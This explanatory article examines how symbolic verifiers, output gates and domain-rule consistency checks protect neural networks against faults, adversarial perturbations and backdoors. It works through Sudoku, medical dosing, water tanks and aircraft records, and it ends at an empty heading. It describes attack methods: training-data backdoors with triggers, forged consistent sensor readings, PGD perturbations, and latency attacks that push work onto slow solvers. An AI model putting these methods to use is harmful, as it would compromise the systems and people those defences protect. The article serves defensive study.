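# Symbolic verification as protection against anomalies and adversarial inputs

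## What would it mean for a system to be immune to anomalies and attacks?

Symbolic verification uses a program to check, by exact calculation, whether a computer system obeys explicit rules written in logic or code. It addresses a weakness of neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples rather than from written instructions. Neural networks tend to do well on inputs that resemble those examples, but they can produce badly wrong outputs when the data is faulty or someone has altered it to mislead them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites altered images that made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

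Most defences against such attacks are empirical. Engineers adopt them because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. NIST contrasts this with cryptography, where proofs establish security under stated conditions, and notes that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. Symbolic verification aims to prove a narrower claim, that the system around the network cannot release an output that breaks a stated rule, even when the network errs. *Functional immunity* is a convenient label for this claim but not an established term.

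### Faults, anomalies, perturbations and backdoors

A sticking valve is a natural fault. It is unintentional and does not adapt to the alarms around it. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) argues that an adversary differs from a fault because an adversary can design a disturbance that stays within the plant's permitted ranges. The study examines anomaly detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real sodium test facility. One of its disturbances moves several temperature sensors together so that the spatial pattern stays plausible, and an alarm that watches each sensor's limits does not go off.

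That disturbance is a *domain-informed anomaly*, a faulty or unusual input that someone designs or recognises using knowledge of the field. *PIA* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) describes a simpler case, in which attackers replay old sensor readings to conceal what they are doing to a water network. Each replayed reading lies in its normal range, but a tank's level has to change by inflow minus outflow, so a replayed level may no longer fit the live flow readings. A defender can check for this mismatch, but an attacker who knows the relation can try to forge all the readings involved.

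An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to an input, often small, that an attacker chooses to make a model err. The attacker may want one particular wrong output, such as "speed limit 80" for a stop sign (a targeted attack), or any wrong output (an untargeted attack). The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of eligible inputs on which the attack succeeds.

A *backdoor* requires a hand in the making of the model. The attacker plants a hidden behaviour during training, commonly by tampering with a small part of the training data, and later sets it off with a trigger such as a white square in the corner of a picture. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, write the aim as a pair of equations. For a model f, an ordinary input x with right answer y, a function τ that inserts the trigger and a target y* of the attacker's choosing:

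f(x) = y  and  f(τ(x)) = y*

The left-hand equation is what makes backdoors awkward to find. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary accuracy tests turn up nothing.

### Why random noise is a poor test of an attack

A natural way to test a network is to add random noise to its inputs and count the errors. This measures robustness to random noise, but it reveals little about robustness to an attacker who searches for the worst change available. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much the two kinds of robustness can differ.

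An input can be treated as a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each pixel or sensor reading. Suppose a flat boundary separates the inputs labelled "cat" from those labelled "dog", and the point lies at distance r from it. An attacker who knows the shortest way to the boundary can alter the label with a change of size r. Random noise has no preferred direction, so when d is large, nearly all of the noise moves the point parallel to the boundary, and only about 1/√d of its length moves the point towards it. The noise must therefore be roughly √d times as large as the attacker's change to alter the label. Fawzi and colleagues proved that this holds with high probability for flat boundaries, and for curved ones if the curvature is small enough.

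A picture of 50 by 50 grey pixels has 2,500 dimensions, so √d is 50. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) examines a linear classifier of this size with a stricter measure, which tolerates a changed label in only 1% of cases, and still finds it at least 15 times as robust to random noise as to an attacker. In that example, the change an attacker needs stays at size 0.1 as dimensions are added, while the tolerable noise keeps growing. A partly random attack can also succeed. If the attacker can search only a randomly chosen subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions, the necessary change is about 10 times the minimum, which may still be too small to see in a large image.

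The difference between resisting attacks and tolerating random changes also matters for training. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of training methods, distinguishes adversarial robustness (whether any harmful change exists within the limit) from probabilistic robustness (how likely a correct answer is under random changes). Training on worst-case examples improved both but somewhat reduced accuracy on clean inputs. Methods aimed at random changes kept more of the clean accuracy but protected less against the worst case. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), which proposes one such method, also reports slightly lower worst-case accuracy than standard adversarial training. Good results under noise or natural faults are therefore no evidence of immunity to attack.

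### Rules and the programs that check them

A *specification* is the set of explicit rules that an output or behaviour must satisfy. In Sudoku, the rules are that each digit occurs exactly once in every row, column and box. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) gives more industrial examples, such as requiring that a system never enter an unsafe state or that it reach a desired state within a given time. A *symbolic verifier* is a program that decides by logic or exact calculation whether something satisfies the specification. For Sudoku, a few lines of code that look for repeated digits are enough.

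A verifier is *sound* if everything it accepts satisfies the specification. A Sudoku checker that looks at rows and columns but not boxes is unsound, because it will accept some invalid grids. A verifier is *complete* if it accepts everything that satisfies the specification. Soundness is easy to achieve without completeness. A program that rejects every grid is sound, but it is useless because it never accepts a valid one.

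In a *neuro-symbolic system*, a neural network and explicit rules jointly produce the output. In the standard toy example, which Corallo and colleagues also use, a network recognises the digits in two pictures and a short logic program adds them. The symbols that the network passes to the rules, such as "digit 3", are called *concepts*, and they can be wrong without anybody noticing. Suppose that 3s and 5s always occur together in the training pictures, and that the network has learned to call every 3 a 5 and every 5 a 3. The program still returns the correct sum, 8, even though both concepts are wrong. Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*.

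### The claim as a formula

Write F for the whole system, with the network, the verifier and whatever happens after a rejection all included. Let A be a set of inputs and S a specification. Functional immunity is then the claim:

for every x in A, the released output F(x) satisfies S

The claim covers every input x, so a success rate of 99.9% on a million inputs does not establish it, and a single counterexample refutes it. By convention, a system that releases nothing for some x does not violate S on that input.

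However, the formula means little until A and S are specified. If A contains only the inputs of a test set, the formula just restates a test result. If S only requires the output to be a number, almost any program satisfies it. Blakely is unusually explicit about A. It assumes that disturbances stay within a measured range for each sensor and that the attacker does not query the detector or tune the attack against it. Its results do not extend to attackers who do, since they would be stronger than any in the study.

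The claim also depends on parts of the system that must work as intended and that the attacker must not be able to corrupt, and these are easy to leave unnamed. Corallo and colleagues state that the attacker may tamper with training images and their labels, but not with the logic program, the learning algorithm or the additional context that the program uses. *CPUNeSy* (2026), on a system that controls which statements a model may write into a store of facts, states a theorem that assumes two parts are sound. One is the verifier of the logical steps. The other is the checker that compares each statement with its source, because valid inference from a misread source would not be enough.

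The verifier is also among the parts that must be trusted. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) points out that programs for proving properties of neural networks have had implementation bugs and rounding errors, which an attacker can exploit. One remedy is to have the verifier write out its proof and have a much simpler program check it. This reduces the number of parts that must be trusted, though some remain.

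The established terms for such claims cover different things. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a paper on networks that solve constraint puzzles, use the term *certified correctness* and count a system as certified only when each output passes a symbolic check before it reaches the user. Here "correct" means "satisfies the constraints", so the guarantee depends heavily on the trusted parts. In their example, a neuro-symbolic Sudoku solver satisfies all the constraints given the digits its network has read, but if the network misreads a digit, the solver produces a flawless solution to the wrong puzzle. *Certified robustness* refers to proofs that a model's output keeps some property under a whole set of altered inputs. *Robust by design* is a looser term that describes the reputation of neuro-symbolic models more than a theorem about them, and Corallo and colleagues doubt that this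 reputation is deserved in general.

### Four goals that are easy to confuse

People who want a system to be "safe from attacks" may want its output to obey the rules, to be correct, to stay the same when an attacker alters the input, or to keep arriving. Even in ordinary cases, a system can meet one of these goals and fail another.

In a hypothetical example, a program recommends the daily dose of a medicine and must follow a rule that every dose be between 5 and 20 milligrams. One patient has weak kidneys and needs 6 milligrams. An attacker alters the kidney reading in the patient's record.

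| What happens | Obeys the rule | Correct | Unchanged by the attack | Gives an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program recommended 6 mg before the attack and now releases 18 mg | yes | no | no | yes |
| The program releases 18 mg with or without the attack | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The program recommended 6 mg before and now releases 6.5 mg, with no medical difference | yes | yes | no | yes |
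| The network now proposes 60 mg and the verifier withholds it | yes | no dose | no | no |

The rule holds in every row, yet in two of them the patient gets three times the right dose. The system is functionally immune under this specification, but that immunity does not protect the patient from the wrong dose. NIST would class the attack in the top row as an integrity violation, since it changes the output to serve the attacker's purpose. An attacker who can cause the rejection in the bottom row for every patient on the ward comes close to causing what NIST calls an availability breakdown.

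A rule that lowers the maximum dose for patients with weak kidneys helps against a network that ignores the kidney reading. It doesn't help against the attack just described if the verifier takes the reading from the same altered record, because the false value raises both the recommended dose and the maximum. The verifier needs a second, trustworthy source for the reading. Obeying the rules guarantees a correct answer only when the rules determine what that answer is, as in a Sudoku with one solution and correctly read clues, and this is seldom the case in medicine.

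Komendantskaya gives the usual formal definition of stability: a network f is robust around an input x̂ if, for every x within a distance ε of x̂, the output f(x) lies within a distance δ of f(x̂). The definition does not require f(x̂) to be correct. If it is correct, and the alterations do not change the true answer, stability protects correctness. But a real decline in the patient's kidney function should change the dose, so the *perturbation set*, the exact set of altered inputs that a proof covers, should exclude such changes.

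### Where the rules can enter

Rules on the data check the input before it reaches the network or while the network runs. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues use physical relations to compute *residuals*, the differences between predicted values and sensor readings, and raise an alarm when a residual grows too large. Such a check can expose bad input, but it gives no assurance about what the network will do with input that passes.

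Rules can also shape the network during training. A logical rule is either true or false, but training needs a quantity it can reduce gradually, so designers first turn the rule into a graded penalty. *NeuroShield* (2026) brings symbolic reasoning into learning to try to make a network harder to fool. A low penalty on the training examples does not prove that the network follows the rule for every x in A.

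At the output, a gate can hold back whatever the verifier rejects, or a final layer can give forbidden answers zero probability. *DSTAN-Med* (2026), a paper on attacks against networked medical devices, argues for applying rules here rather than during training. It cites earlier work in which imposing clinical ranges as hard penalties during training made a detector less sensitive, and instead applies the ranges as a fixed filter after the network. Staff can then change a range without retraining.

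The remaining option is to prove, before anyone uses the network, that its output satisfies a property over the whole perturbation set. Such a proof is called a *certificate*. Komendantskaya illustrates the idea with a car that follows another at a relative speed v and can brake with strength B, so its stopping distance is v²/2B. The network must command braking of at least B whenever the gap exceeds v²/2B. This property describes the network's inputs and outputs, which in practice are rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A second proof must translate it into metres and seconds, and a third must show from the laws of motion that the cars never touch.

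## How can a check on outputs work whatever the input was?

A certificate like the one for the braking car requires analyzing the network itself, whereas an output gate examines only the network's answers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes an early output gate, called a *shield*, that keeps a learning program's decisions within logical safety rules without using any information about how the program learns. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes a version that overrides an action only if the system would otherwise be certain to break the specification.

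Kong and colleagues, in their position paper on constraint puzzles, make the gate mandatory for every answer. A network f proposes an answer to the input x, and a verifier tests it against a set of constraints C. If the answer fails, a symbolic solver g, which searches for an answer by logic, takes over. The output ŷ is therefore:

ŷ = f(x)  if Verify(f(x), C) = True

ŷ = g(x)  otherwise

The *certification invariant* requires every output to pass a symbolic check, so a system can't run its verifier only when the network seems unsure. In the full design, the verifier also reports what went wrong, for instance that a row contains the same digit twice, and the network may try again a few times before the solver takes over.

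### Why the guarantee covers every input

Assume that the verifier is sound, that the solver returns only answers that satisfy C, and that no output can bypass them. For any input x, if the verifier accepts f(x), the system releases f(x), which satisfies C because the verifier is sound. If the verifier rejects f(x), the system releases the solver's answer g(x), which satisfies C by assumption. The released output therefore satisfies C for every input.

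The argument doesn't depend on any property of the network f or the input x. It holds whether the network is excellent, random or backdoored, and even if the input comes from a broken sensor or an attacker. In the formula for functional immunity, A can therefore be the set of all inputs that the system accepts. But the proof applies only when its premises hold, and each of them can fail in practice.

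Without a sound verifier, wrong answers can pass. Kong and colleagues extend their design to computer code, where the verifier is a compiler or a set of tests. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote its own tests for short Python exercises and revised its programs when they failed. This raised its success rate from 80% to 91%. But a program can pass its tests and still be wrong on other inputs, so the proof does not apply. It does apply to their example from mathematics, where the kernel of the proof language Lean checks every step. The system BFS-Prover-V2 proved 95.08% of the problems in a standard collection this way. It found no proof for the rest, and the kernel would have rejected a false one.

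If the solver is unsound, the fallback can return wrong answers. Kong and colleagues' algorithm, as printed, returns the solver's answer without verifying it, which fits poorly with their own invariant. A simple repair is to verify the solver's answer too and withhold it if it fails. The proof then no longer depends on the solver, which is usually a much longer program than the verifier and has more room for bugs.

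The constraints must also include every condition that a correct output has to meet. The Sudoku checker in the same paper tests rows, columns and boxes, but not whether the finished grid keeps the printed clues. A network that returned the same memorised valid grid for every puzzle would pass each time. The constraints have to depend on the puzzle, so C should be C(x).

Finally, the check protects the user only if every route from the network to the user passes through it. An unguarded route can be hard to spot in a system with several computers. *Verifying Graceful Degradation in a Distributed Malware-Detection System with SPIN* (2026) considers a server whose reply arrives after the requesting machine has stopped waiting for it. Each request carries an identifier, so the machine can recognise and discard the late reply.

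The verifier does not have to be complete. If it rejects some good answers, the solver does more work, but no bad answer gets out.

### What the gate costs in Sudoku

Kong and colleagues chose Sudoku because checking a grid is far easier than filling one in. Their main figures come from *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024), which introduced AKOrN, a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators. After training on puzzles with 31 to 42 clues, AKOrN solved all the test puzzles of that kind and 89.5% of harder puzzles, which had 17 to 34 clues.

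Suppose that the network takes about 10 milliseconds (ms) and the check less than a thousandth of a millisecond, as Kong and colleagues estimate. The verifier accepts 89.5% of the proposals and sends the other 10.5% to the solver. If the solver takes T ms, the mean time per puzzle is

10 + 0.105T ms.

An attacker who makes every proposal fail raises this to

10 + T ms.

Every released grid still obeys the rules, so the attack has only caused a delay, whose length depends on T. Kong and colleagues report a time of 0.042 ms on the hardest puzzles for Tdoku, a specialised Sudoku solver. *G-RRM* (Bertram, Bhavnani and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean of 4.3 ms on ordinary 9×9 grids and 73 ms on 25×25 grids for CaDiCaL, a general-purpose logic solver. The table uses the network's 10 ms and 10.5% failure rate throughout, although both figures are for 9×9 grids.

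| Solver time T | Ordinary mean | Mean under attack | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.042 ms (Tdoku, hardest 9×9) | 10.004 ms | 10.042 ms | 1.004 times |
| 4.3 ms (CaDiCaL, 9×9) | 10.5 ms | 14.3 ms | 1.4 times |
| 73 ms (CaDiCaL, 25×25) | 17.7 ms | 83 ms | 4.7 times |
| 1,000 ms (hypothetical) | 115 ms | 1,010 ms | 8.8 times |

With Tdoku as the solver, the attack is pointless. The network is also pointless if the puzzle arrives as typed digits, because the solver alone is over 200 times as fast. The design saves time only when the solver is slow, but a slow solver also gives the attacker more to gain. As the solver's time T grows, the slowdown from the attack approaches a factor of 1/0.105, or about 9.5.

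The calculation also overstates the network's accuracy for a single 10 ms run. AKOrN reached 89.5% by starting from 4,096 random states for each puzzle and picking the most promising result, which takes far more work. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026) lists its accuracy with a single start as 51.7%. At that rate, even without an attacker, the solver handles nearly half of all puzzles and the mean time is 10 + 0.483T ms.

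### Attacks on speed and availability

Some attacks aim to slow a system down. *A Panda?* (2020) examined networks that save time by stopping early on easy inputs, and found that imperceptible changes to an input could remove the saving. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) survey later attacks in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*. Many of them exploit systems whose average running time is well below their maximum, such as a gate with a slow fallback. The answers may stay correct during an attack, so a monitor that tracks only accuracy can miss it. Limiting the number of requests doesn't help much either, because one ordinary-looking request can require a lot of computation.

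Whether the delay amounts to a failure depends on the rest of the system, including factors Gu and colleagues point to, such as spare capacity, queues and time limits. For example, if one machine handles the 25×25 case from the table, one puzzle at a time, it normally takes 17.7 ms per puzzle and can solve 56 a second, which is enough if 30 arrive each second. If an attacker sends a fraction *a* of those puzzles, and all of the attacker's puzzles fail the check, the mean time becomes 10 + (0.105 + 0.895*a*) × 73 ms. Once *a* exceeds about 24%, the machine can't keep up. The queue then grows for as long as the attack lasts, delaying honest users too.

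The attacker may also be able to increase T. No known method solves every large Sudoku quickly, so an attacker can look for puzzles that both mislead the network and take the solver a long time. Bertram and colleagues show how much solving times can vary. A simple solver that fills cells by trial and error reached 2,865 dead ends on the median 9×9 puzzle and 192,185 on the worst. When a network suggested which digits to try first, the median fell to zero, but the worst case rose to 555,689. The suggestions affected only the order of the search, so bad ones slowed the solver without making the final grid wrong.

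If the network may retry k times before the solver takes over, an attacker who defeats every attempt raises the total time to 10(k + 1) + T ms. An operator can cap the retries and the solver's running time, but must then decide what the system does when time runs out. Kong and colleagues suggest releasing a safe template, a prepared answer known to obey the rules. In many settings no such template exists, and designers fall back on a weaker check. In the malware system described earlier, a computer that cannot reach its servers can scan files against a reduced local database, which may miss malware that the servers would have caught. An attacker who overloads the servers then weakens the computer's protection as well as causing a delay.

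Withholding an output can also be harmful, because a moving vehicle keeps moving when its controller sends no command. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) proves safety for a control system with an emergency stopping controller, but the proof assumes that the switch to this controller is instantaneous and requires that it happen while the system is still in a state from which the controller can keep it safe.

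### A valid solution to the wrong puzzle

The gate can miss the misread digit mentioned earlier. When a Sudoku arrives as a photograph, the verifier and the solver both rely on a network's reading of the clues. Let c be the printed clues and ĉ the clues as the network read them. The user wants a grid that satisfies C(c), but the gate guarantees only that the grid satisfies C(ĉ). If the network reads a printed 3 as an 8 and the altered puzzle has a solution, the gate will certify that solution.

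Sometimes the false 8 clashes with another clue or leaves the puzzle without any solution, and the solver reports a contradiction. *Casper* (2026) reports a system for handwritten puzzles, with 36 clues on average, that uses the Sudoku constraints to correct its results and recovers from almost 95% of digit-reading errors. But these were the network's ordinary mistakes. An attacker who can choose which digit the network misreads, and as what, can look for a change that leaves the puzzle solvable, and the solver then finds no contradiction.

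### Softened rules and optional tools

Kong and colleagues compare their mandatory gate with two looser ways of combining networks with rules. One softens the rules so that a network can learn them, as in SATNet, a 2019 design that uses a smooth approximation of the constraints. SATNet solved 98.3% of Sudoku puzzles with 31 to 42 clues but only 3.2% of those with 17 to 34, although the rules were the same. Kong and colleagues blame the final step, in which SATNet rounds its smooth values to whole digits, because rounding can break a constraint and nothing checks for this.

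SATNet's soft rules did not prevent its collapse, but the result is weaker evidence against soft rules in particular than it looks. In the same comparison, an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, fell from 98.6% to 5.2% without them. Behind a mandatory gate, even SATNet would release only valid grids. The solver would have to produce 96.8% of them, so an attack meant to slow the system down could add very little further delay.

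In the other arrangement, a language model decides when to call a solver. Kong and colleagues note that the model can answer without calling the solver, describe the problem to it incorrectly, or ignore a correct result. Chiatti and colleagues also call the choice of tool and the use of its results brittle. With a mandatory gate, the surrounding program runs the check every time and the model cannot overrule it. An incorrect description of the problem is still a danger, for the same reason as a misread clue.

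Kong and colleagues place LLM-Modulo among these optional-tool systems, which seems unfair. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), a language model proposes plans and external critics test each one, and the guarantee depends on those critics being sound. The real difference is that LLM-Modulo relies on the model to produce a good plan eventually, while Kong and colleagues have a solver in reserve. Kambhampati and colleagues also tried letting GPT-4 criticise its own solutions to graph-colouring problems. It did worse than without the criticism because it failed to recognise correct colourings and moved on to wrong ones. Newer models may judge better, but a judge that sometimes accepts a wrong answer is still unsound, so the guarantee no longer holds.

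Networks are also improving at the puzzles. Kong and colleagues say they would consider their position refuted if a purely neural system, with no rules built in, broke the constraints in fewer than 1% of cases on an unfamiliar test set fixed in advance. The best system they cite, AKOrN, failed on 10.5%. Etcheverry and colleagues have since reported a failure rate of 1.5% on the harder puzzles, using 2,048 runs per puzzle. A network may well get below 1% soon. That would weaken the claim that networks cannot learn such rules reliably, but the case for a gate against attackers would stand, because an attacker can search for the remaining failures.

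### When nobody can write down all the rules

One objection is that Sudoku's rules are exact, complete and permanent, whereas a company that plans deliveries or checks contracts has rules that are vague, partly unknown or in conflict. Kong and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend the design only where somebody can state hard constraints, checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and violations are expensive. They think many industrial problems qualify, including scheduling and product configuration.

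When a task qualifies only in part, they propose certifying that part. In drug discovery, a verifier could enforce the rules about how many bonds each atom can form and leave a network to predict toxicity. They regard this as strictly better than no certification. That is true for chemical bonds, but an attacker who wants a toxic compound to pass as safe doesn't need to break any bond rules. Writing even a partial rule can take real knowledge of the field. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* gives the main drawback of its approach as the designer's need for at least a rough model of which actions are unsafe in which situations.

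Some requirements on a delivery route are much easier to check than others. Kong and colleagues cite neural route planners for problems with 100 stops, each with a time window. One planner broke a constraint on 38.22% of the problems, and a later method that repeatedly corrects its routes reduced this to 0.03%. A verifier can find the remaining failures by following each route once and comparing arrival times with the windows. If the route must also be the shortest possible, no comparably fast check is known, because the verifier would have to rule out every shorter route.

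## Which anomalies do domain rules catch, and which pass?

Domain knowledge can sometimes expose bad input that an output gate would miss. A *consistency check* tests whether the fields of a record, or the readings of several sensors, fit known relations, often by computing residuals. For example, an aircraft's range depends on its weight and fuel, a network protocol permits only certain services, and a tank fills only if water flows into it.

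### One rule for a water tank

Suppose that sensors report the inflow and outflow of a tank and the rise in its contents, all in litres a minute. If water has no other way in or out, the residual

r = rise − (inflow − outflow)

should be zero. Sensors are never perfectly accurate, so the check raises an alarm only when r is more than 0.5 above or below zero.

| What happens | Inflow reading | Outflow reading | Reported rise | Residual | Result |
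|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | passes |
| The reported rise is false | 5 | 3 | 9 | 7 | alarm |
| Someone also falsifies the inflow | 12 | 3 | 9 | 0 | passes |
| The tank leaks 0.4 | 5 | 3 | 1.6 | −0.4 | passes |
| Rain adds 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | alarm |

In the third row, two false readings agree with each other and pass. In the last row, every reading is true, but the alarm goes off because the rule leaves out rain. Both errors occur because the check tests only whether the readings fit its model of the tank. Adding a rain gauge to the rule would prevent the false alarm, but it would also give an attacker one more reading to forge.

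The leak loses 576 litres a day. A smaller tolerance would catch it but would also cause more alarms from ordinary sensor error. The operator could also compare totals over a whole day, which helps if the sensors' errors cancel out over time. But an inflow meter that always reads 0.4 litres per minute too high produces the same residual as the leak.

### Finding the false reading

A residual of 7 does not show which reading is wrong. The level sensor may be reporting 9 when the true rise is 2, or the inflow meter may be reporting 5 when the true inflow is 12. Telling these cases apart requires another relation that involves only one of the two sensors.

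*NeSySpec* (Basciano, Antenori and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks aircraft specifications against 12 relations between numbers such as mass, wingspan and thrust. One relation is the exact identity that a wing's aspect ratio equals its span squared divided by its area. Most of the others require a quantity to lie in a normal range, which the program learns from the records of 44 aircraft and from corrupted copies of them. The program calculates how badly a record violates each relation and reports the worst violation. It then looks for the false field by changing one field at a time and checking which small change makes the record consistent again.

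One test record describes a narrow-body airliner with a maximum take-off mass of 68,000 kg. Its true thrust is 192.2 kilonewtons (kN), which is 0.288 times its weight and inside the learned range of 0.278 to 0.332. The corrupted record gives 160.17 kN, which lowers the ratio to 0.240, and the program flags this relation as the worst violation. A mass that was too high would also lower the ratio, but changing the mass would disturb the relations for wing loading, range and empty weight. The program correctly identifies the thrust as the corrupted value and proposes replacing it with 204.59 kN, about 6% above the true value.

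Basciano and colleagues tested the program on 16 aircraft types from families it had not seen in training, using two sets of artificial errors. For the first set, which they call generated corruptions, a separate rule checker decided which errors to keep and which relations each one violated. For the second, the labels depended only on what had changed in the record.

| Task | Generated corruptions | Independently labelled errors |
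|---|---|---|
| Name the violated relation | 94.2% | 78.6% |
| Locate the altered field | 74.2% | 59.3% |

The 94.2% and 59.3% in the abstract come from different tasks and different errors, so the difference between them is not a drop in performance. Each row of the table gives a fairer comparison, though not an exact one. In the independent set, the program gets credit for naming any relation that involves the altered field, even if the error doesn't violate that relation.

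The program did better than older methods. Fellegi–Holt editing, a classical technique for correcting statistical records, identified the violated relation in 79.5% of the generated corruptions. A search for the fewest fields to change located the altered field in 30.6% of the independently labelled errors when it chose at random between equally good answers, and in 45.3% when every tie was resolved correctly.

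### Errors that break no rule

The generated corruptions are a good test of diagnosis but a poor test of how many errors the rules can catch, because the program that made them discarded any error it could not get to break a rule. It changed a field by 5% or 10% and, if the rule checker found no violation, kept doubling the change for up to six attempts.

The independent set has no such filter. It contains 1,810 altered records, most with one field changed by up to 80% and some with a block of fields from another class of aircraft. About a third of them (613) violate none of the relations, even with ranges fitted to all 107 aircraft in the study. Basciano and colleagues conclude that no physical check can flag these records. This holds for the relations in their study, but an additional relation might expose some of the errors.

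Their experiments support this. They retrained the program with fewer relations and measured how well it ranked altered records as more suspicious than unaltered ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the independent errors, it scored 0.535 with one relation and 0.723 with all twelve. Each added relation helped less than the one before. The score depended closely on how many of the errors changed a field that at least one relation used. None of the twelve relations uses the aircraft's ceiling, the greatest altitude it can reach, so a false value there cannot change the verdict.

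All the errors in the study are artificial, so we cannot tell from these figures what share of real mistakes would break a rule. A misplaced decimal point probably would, but a figure copied from a slightly different variant of the same aircraft might not.

### Learned rules and false alarms

On clean records and copies with slight random noise, Basciano and colleagues' program reported a violation in 7.4% of its checks. Most of these violations came from two relations that simplify the physics. One calculates the lift needed in cruise from the maximum take-off mass, although an aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel. The other predicts range from values shared by a whole class of aircraft. The true range of the airliner above is 5,750 km, just below the learned limit of 5,830 km, so the program reports a violation even in its clean record. That record's overall score stays below the alarm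 threshold because the program averages over all the relations.

Rules can also come entirely from data. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learned them from records of network traffic and phishing websites. Their algorithm starts with every rule it can express and deletes each one that an observed record breaks. Suppose the records show remote logins (SSH) only over TCP, clock synchronisation (NTP) only over UDP, and address look-ups (DNS) over both. The surviving rules then amount to no SSH over UDP and no NTP over TCP. If the data happened to contain no DNS over TCP, a false rule forbidding it would also survive. The network data, which had 11 features per record, left 5,330 rules.

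The choice of candidate rules determines how strict the check is. With the most specific candidates, the surviving rules accept only the training records. This check is sound if those records are valid, but it is useless on new data. Sheatsley and colleagues chose the most general candidates to give the attacker as much freedom as possible, and the resulting rules may accept some combinations that could never occur.

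Even these permissive rules raised false alarms. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned them from the training data alone, 1.7% of the unaltered network test records and 0.45% of the websites broke at least one rule. At the 1.7% rate, a network with a million unaltered flows a day would produce 17,000 false alarms daily. The researchers suggest using violations to pick out traffic to inspect more closely, and treating a rising violation rate as a sign that normal traffic has changed and the rules are out of date.

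### Failures missing from the list

Some checks compare the data with a list of known failures. *Towards Generalizable Context-Aware Anomaly Detection* (Zou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes one for cloud servers. Language models read a server's metrics, such as processor load and network traffic, together with its event logs, and propose a diagnosis from the list. A symbolic verifier then checks whether the metrics have the expected pattern and searches the logs for expected keywords. For ransomware, for example, the metrics should show spikes in processor, memory and disk use, and the logs should contain file errors or a ransom note. The verifier accepts a diagnosis only if both the metrics and the logs match it. This is possible because the list is fixed; a free-text report would first have to be translated into logic, which could introduce errors.

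The benchmark's 1,252 cases cover 28 kinds of failure or attack and 16 normal situations that look suspicious, such as a nightly backup that sends a whole database to another machine. Zou and colleagues ran the system on six language models, with and without the verifier.

| Average over six models | Language model alone | System without verifier | System with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cases wrongly flagged | 62.6% | 16.9% | 12.9% |
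| Anomalies detected | 87.1% | 92.0% | 93.1% |
| Scenario correctly identified | 62.6% | 73.2% | 76.3% |

Removing the verifier raises false alarms by four percentage points and lowers accuracy in identifying the scenario by about three points. Most of the improvement over a plain language model comes from dividing the work among several specialised agents. The verifier's effect varied widely between models. It reduced false alarms from 24.1% to 14.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite but only from 10.4% to 9.3% with GPT-4o. All six models are now old, and newer ones may gain less. The results may also overstate the rules' benefit, because another language model generated the cases from descriptions of the scenarios, and data from real servers is probably messier.

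When the verifier rejects a diagnosis, the system tries the other scenarios on its list. It reports one that passes or, after a set number of attempts, gives no diagnosis. It therefore cannot correctly diagnose a kind of failure that is not on the list. At best it gives no diagnosis, and at worst the verifier wrongly confirms a listed scenario with similar symptoms. The scores in the table do not measure this risk, because the verifier has rules for the benchmark's scenarios.

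Zou and colleagues also tested the system on three older collections of logs, where it performed roughly as well as specialised methods. Because they first adapted the instructions and workflow to the new data, this shows that engineers can move the system to a new setting, but not how the original list handles unexpected anomalies.

Lengthening the list also made the system less accurate. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it correctly identified 100% of cases when choosing among 5 scenarios, 98% among 10, and 79% among 29. Even a listed anomaly may go undetected. As Zou and colleagues describe the design, the system reads the logs only after the metrics look abnormal. Their list includes rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's access, but gives no metric pattern for them. A rootkit that leaves the metrics unchanged should therefore never reach the log check.

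### Attacks that ignore the rules

Much of the early research on adversarial perturbations used images, where an attacker can change almost any pixel independently. In network traffic, some fields limit the values that others can take. A record that combines UDP with TCP-only flags cannot describe a real flow, so a system can discard it without running the neural network.

Sheatsley and colleagues measured how often a standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), produces records that break the learned rules. PGD changes a record's features in small steps, in the direction that most increases the network's error, without accounting for how the features relate to each other. Up to 82% of the records it produced broke the rules.

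A solver then tried to make each invalid record comply with the rules by changing up to a fifth of its features. Some repaired records no longer fooled the network, and the solver could not repair about 40% of the invalid records from the phishing data. Enforcing the rules restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy. However, this figure counts every record that still broke a rule as correctly classified. That is reasonable if the system discards such records, but the figure then measures the accuracy of the network and the filter together, and the network itself is no harder to fool than before.

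The same idea can work for images if the network assigns several labels at once. Every cat is an animal, so an image labeled "cat" but not "animal" is suspect. *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) used such rules to detect attacks. The method was effective without training on examples of attacks, especially when the attacker didn't know the rules. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2023), a thesis by co-author Sotgiu, gives an example in which such an attacker gets the network to label an albatross as an ostrich, but the combined labels still violate the rules badly enough for the system to reject the picture.

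### Attacks that fit the rules

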